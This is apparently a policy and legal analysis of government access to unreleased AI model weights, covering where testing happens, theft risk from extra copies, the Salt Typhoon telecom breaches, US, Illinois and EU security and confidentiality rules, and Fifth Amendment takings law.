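An agency that wants to test an unreleased model for a month could run its tests on the developer's machines. The developer could instead install the model in a secure government building and remove it afterwards, or give the agency a copy to keep.

| | On the developer's machines | In a secure government building | Transferred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
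| **Who can copy the weights** | The developer's staff, and possibly testers with very deep access | Whoever administers the machines, which could be the developer or the agency | The agency, and anyone it shares the copy with |
| **Who must detect a theft** | The developer | Mainly the agency, which controls the building and the network | Whoever holds the copy |
| **What remains after the test** | Results, and what the testers remember | The same, if the developer removes or wipes the drives | A working copy |

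Testing on the developer's machines is safest for the weights because it creates no new copy. It can still expose the developer's know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a visitor could pick up some of it from a screen.

When a model runs in a government building, its protection depends heavily on who administers the machines. If the agency's own administrators have full control, the developer is in much the same position as if it had given the agency a copy that the agency promised to delete. Better hardware could help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes devices that would keep weights in protected hardware, which could let developers install models at highly sensitive national security sites where today's chips don't protect them well enough.

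Once the agency has its own copy, the developer cannot look for signs of theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs to catch someone smuggling the weights out, and aims to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. But only the agency could run such a check on a disconnected government network.

### Is the government a better guard than the developer?

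The government might guard a copy of the weights better than the developer does. RAND's report on securing weights grades defences from level 1 to 5. Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading developers are finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3.

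*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts the requirements for level 5. The weights would be kept in "enclaves" on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave it, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft's sponsors want developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. If a developer did so and then gave an agency a copy of the weights, the agency would need to build something similar to keep the copy as secure.

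Governments have some security advantages over developers. They can put staff through security clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet people well enough without government help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers also lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats. It found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, though a careful theft might go undetected.

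When an agency holds a copy of a model, the developer still has the original. The copy therefore adds to the risk of theft even if the agency guards it better than the developer guards the original.

### An illustration: one copy or five?

Suppose each site holding the weights has an independent 2% chance each year of having them stolen (an invented figure). With five sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Over five years, it is about 40%. Even one theft matters, because the thief could strip the model's safeguards and pass it on.

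In practice, some sites are safer than others. If four of the five have a 2% risk but the fifth, perhaps a small contractor, has a 10% risk, the total risk rises to 17%. A very secure site with a 0.5% risk would add only about half a percentage point to the developer's own 2%. Where the copies go therefore matters at least as much as how many there are, especially since a competent attacker will look for the weakest site.

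Real sites are not independent either. Five sites that use the same software or supplier may share a flaw. If each still had a 2% risk but they always failed together, the chance of at least one theft would be 2% rather than 9.6%. But a supplier with access to all five is a more tempting target, which may raise the risk at every site.

### Did mandated access let Salt Typhoon in?

The best-known evidence on the security of mandated access comes from telephone networks. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group with suspected links to the Chinese state, breached at least nine US telecoms and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

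The Salt Typhoon hackers got into the systems that hold police wiretap requests at several telecom companies (Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025)). The FBI and CISA, the US cyber-security agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests.

This shows that hackers can reach a system built for lawful access and that they want what is in it, but not that the system let them in. In 2022 a report commissioned by CISA had already found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks generally, as Gallagher describes. Officials said the campaign began with "much broader" aims (Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024)). The hackers might have breached the same companies if CALEA had never existed, but they would probably have found less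 about whom the police were watching.

The comparison works best for an order, such as a British technical capability notice, that makes a developer maintain a permanent way to deliver users' conversations. It is much weaker for a one-month test on the developer's machines, which need not leave a permanent system behind, or for a copy on a network with no outside connection. But the damage could last longer if weights were stolen, because a phone company that finds an intruder can secure future calls, while a developer can't stop a thief from using weights already copied.

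American regulators also struggled to make companies that must provide government access keep their systems secure. After the hacks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA required phone companies to secure their networks. In November 2025 it withdrew the ruling, which its new chair, Brendan Carr, called "neither lawful nor effective" (Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025)). In its draft order, the FCC argued that the ruling had misread CALEA and was too vague to be effective. A law on access to weights could leave the same gap unless it explicitly covered security.

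The government's own systems are also vulnerable. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of a network it uses to manage wiretaps. The hackers had exploited the infrastructure of a commercial internet supplier, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Sites that share a supplier like this are less independent than they look.

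In August the Justice Department said it had disrupted a Chinese hacking operation whose victims included the department itself, the Senate and the Department of Energy (KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*). The Department of Energy oversees the nuclear-weapons laboratories that run OpenAI's o3. The laboratories' classified network is separate from ordinary office systems, so the break-in is not evidence that hackers could reach the model.

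### Do the rules on protecting weights bind the government?

American rules on protecting weights mostly bind companies. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorization act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The definition of those systems in US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) expressly includes model weights, source code, training data and development methods. The framework's strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that required for national security systems.

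The Pentagon must then impose the framework on companies that develop, store or host AI for it, by amending its purchasing rules or taking similar action. The section sets no deadline for this, but it requires a progress report to Congress within 180 days. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

The framework will also not cover any developer that does not work with the Pentagon. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, identified this as a weakness of security rules tied to government purchases, and added that very strict rules might drive companies away. They thought that covering every developer of high-risk models would require a new law.

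A companion provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required the Pentagon itself to adopt an AI security policy by mid-June 2026. The policy must include protection against tampering and "model extraction" and standards for auditing and monitoring. It would apply to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not to civilian agencies. The section does not mention weights or give developers any way to enforce the policy.

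The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main duty on weights starts on 1 January 2028, when the Act will require developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and develop the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers.

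The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by following a modest plan of its own. An outside auditor must check compliance every year, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as a first for an American state. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois law does not bind a government that holds a copy of a model, because only individuals and nongovernmental bodies can be developers under it. It probably would not help a developer resist a valid federal order either, because a transfer under such an order would be hard to call "unauthorized". A developer has to report stolen weights as a safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so Illinois officials might never learn that weights were stolen from a federal agency.

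The law offers a good template for limiting access. It lets a developer require its auditors to review materials on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove anything. An agency that agreed to the same terms could learn a great deal without creating another location where the materials must be secured.

### Can officials publish or share what they get?

EU law gives officials the clearest duties. Under article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission and national authorities must respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Weights that a developer keeps secret would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret.

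Article 78 still allows officials to exchange information with each other, and with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. A developer harmed by a leak could seek damages from the EU for the Commission's mistakes, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law that caused its loss. Deletion is also hard to verify from outside.

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A convicted employee loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A company can't sue under the Act, but since *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to block a planned disclosure that would violate the Act.

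The Act protects weights less well than it protects documents, because it restricts disclosure but not use. An official could run a secret model for a purpose the developer never agreed to without disclosing anything. The Act also doesn't generally cover contractors' employees, so an agency that lawfully shares weights with a contractor needs a separate confidentiality agreement.

Journalists and competitors can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. Closed weights should easily pass this test if the agency received them under a written promise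 to keep them private. The exemption only permits an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act normally forbids the agency from releasing information the exemption covers.

Safety reports might be harder to protect, especially if the developer has published much of the same information. The developer should mark confidential material when it submits a document, because an agency normally lets companies object before it releases marked material.

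### When does the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The most useful precedent for weights is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a Supreme Court case about pesticides.

To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its health and safety data, which had cost more than $23.6 million to develop. The EPA could use this data when it assessed competitors' products, and could publish some of it. Monsanto sued, arguing that the agency was taking its property.

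In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It also held that Monsanto's continued ability to use its own data was irrelevant, because the value of a trade secret lies in the advantage of having it exclusively. So if an agency copied a developer's weights, it couldn't avoid paying just because the developer still had the original.

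This reasoning is strongest if the agency gives the weights to a rival or publishes them. If the agency only runs the model on its own network, it does not compete with the developer, who may have lost little more than one customer. A court might still find a taking, but the compensation could be closer to a licence fee than to the value of the whole model.

Monsanto's claim depended mainly on what it could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

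- Before October 1972, the law did not say what the EPA could do with the data. The Court found no taking, because the Trade Secrets Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality" and nobody had made Monsanto an express promise.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law promised to protect data that companies had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- From October 1978, the law told companies in advance how the EPA would use and disclose their data. Monsanto submitted it anyway to get permission to sell its products, so there was no taking.

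The Court also refused to stop the EPA from using the data, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act, which allows claims for money against the federal government. So a developer usually can't block a demand for its weights by calling it a taking. It has to argue that the agency has no legal power to make the demand. It might argue this, for example, if the agency relied on the Defense Production Act.

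#### Patents and copyright

A separate law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, lets patent and copyright owners sue the government for money when it uses their work without permission, but they can't stop the use. The law also covers contractors who act for the government with its authorisation. It doesn't give agencies power to demand a copy of the work, and it doesn't mention trade secrets.

A developer could seek compensation under § 1498 if an agency copied the code that runs its model or used a patented method. Copyright protection for the weights is doubtful, because American courts require a human author and a largely automatic process produces the weights. The developer could argue that its engineers chose the data, the design and the training methods, but those choices might not make the weights a human work.

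A developer that wins in court may still recover little money. In *Bitmanagement v. United States*, the Navy copied a German company's 3D software onto more than 400,000 computers. The company won, but the court awarded it only about $154,000, largely because few people had used the program. An agency that copied a model onto several networks but rarely ran it could similarly argue that it owes little.

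#### Assistance laws

The British and Australian assistance laws cover a company's costs, at least in part, but neither clearly compensates it for losing exclusive possession of the weights. A developer could seek that compensation under Australia's constitution, which requires "just terms" when a federal law acquires property, or in British courts, which can consider the human right to property. In either country, the government could reply that it had copied information without taking the company's property. A rated order under the Defense Production Act is a purchase, so the government has to pay, but a copy that nobody has ever sold is hard to price.

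#### If hackers steal the government's copy

A developer may get no compensation if a foreign state steals its weights from an American agency. A claim for a taking normally requires the loss to be the direct or intended result of government action, and an agency with poor security does not intend the theft. The developer could sue for negligence, but the government is generally immune from claims about officials' policy choices, which might include how much security to buy.

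The developer could protect itself better through a contract that specifies the agency's security measures, requires prompt notice of a breach and sets how much the agency would owe if the weights leak. An agency would probably resist that payment term, since a leading model could be worth billions of dollars.

### Is a company that volunteers worse off than one that is ordered?

A company that volunteers its weights generally has a weaker takings claim than one that the government orders to supply them. In *Monsanto*, the Court said that a company that knows the conditions and submits data for an economic benefit "can hardly" complain of a taking, if the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A developer that gives an agency its weights to win a contract fits that description well. It had no right to the contract and could have sold its model to other customers.

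A developer that receives an order gets no such benefit. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that making publishers give the Library of Congress free copies of their books or pay a fine was a taking. The court reasoned that the publishers already had copyright and got nothing extra in return. The government could argue that an order to copy a file is different because the case concerned physical books, but *Monsanto* already protects secrets that have no physical form.

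An order does not guarantee payment. When police lawfully seize property as evidence, courts usually don't consider the seizure a taking, even if the owner is innocent and the property loses its value. If investigators copied a developer's weights for a criminal case, the developer would probably get nothing for the copy itself. It would have a much better claim if an intelligence agency then used that copy.

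It is harder to classify a law that makes disclosure a condition of selling to anyone, as some proposed American testing rules would. The government would cite *Monsanto*, in which the company had to accept the conditions or stop selling its pesticides. The developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which officials required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The Supreme Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property without paying for it. A court that saw advanced AI models as hazardous products would be more likely to follow *Monsanto*.

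A developer that gives access voluntarily can still be better off than one ordered to give it, because it can negotiate terms. If the agency breaks an express promise about who may use the weights, the developer can sue for breach of contract without having to prove a taking. The protections promised under Executive Order 14409 might help in a similar way if the final terms are specific enough to count as a commitment.

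A developer is in the worst position if it volunteers access without such a promise, because it then has no contract term to enforce and only a weak argument that it expected secrecy. If an agency wants a copy of the weights but won't limit how it uses them, the developer may do better to decline and see whether the agency has the power to order their disclosure.
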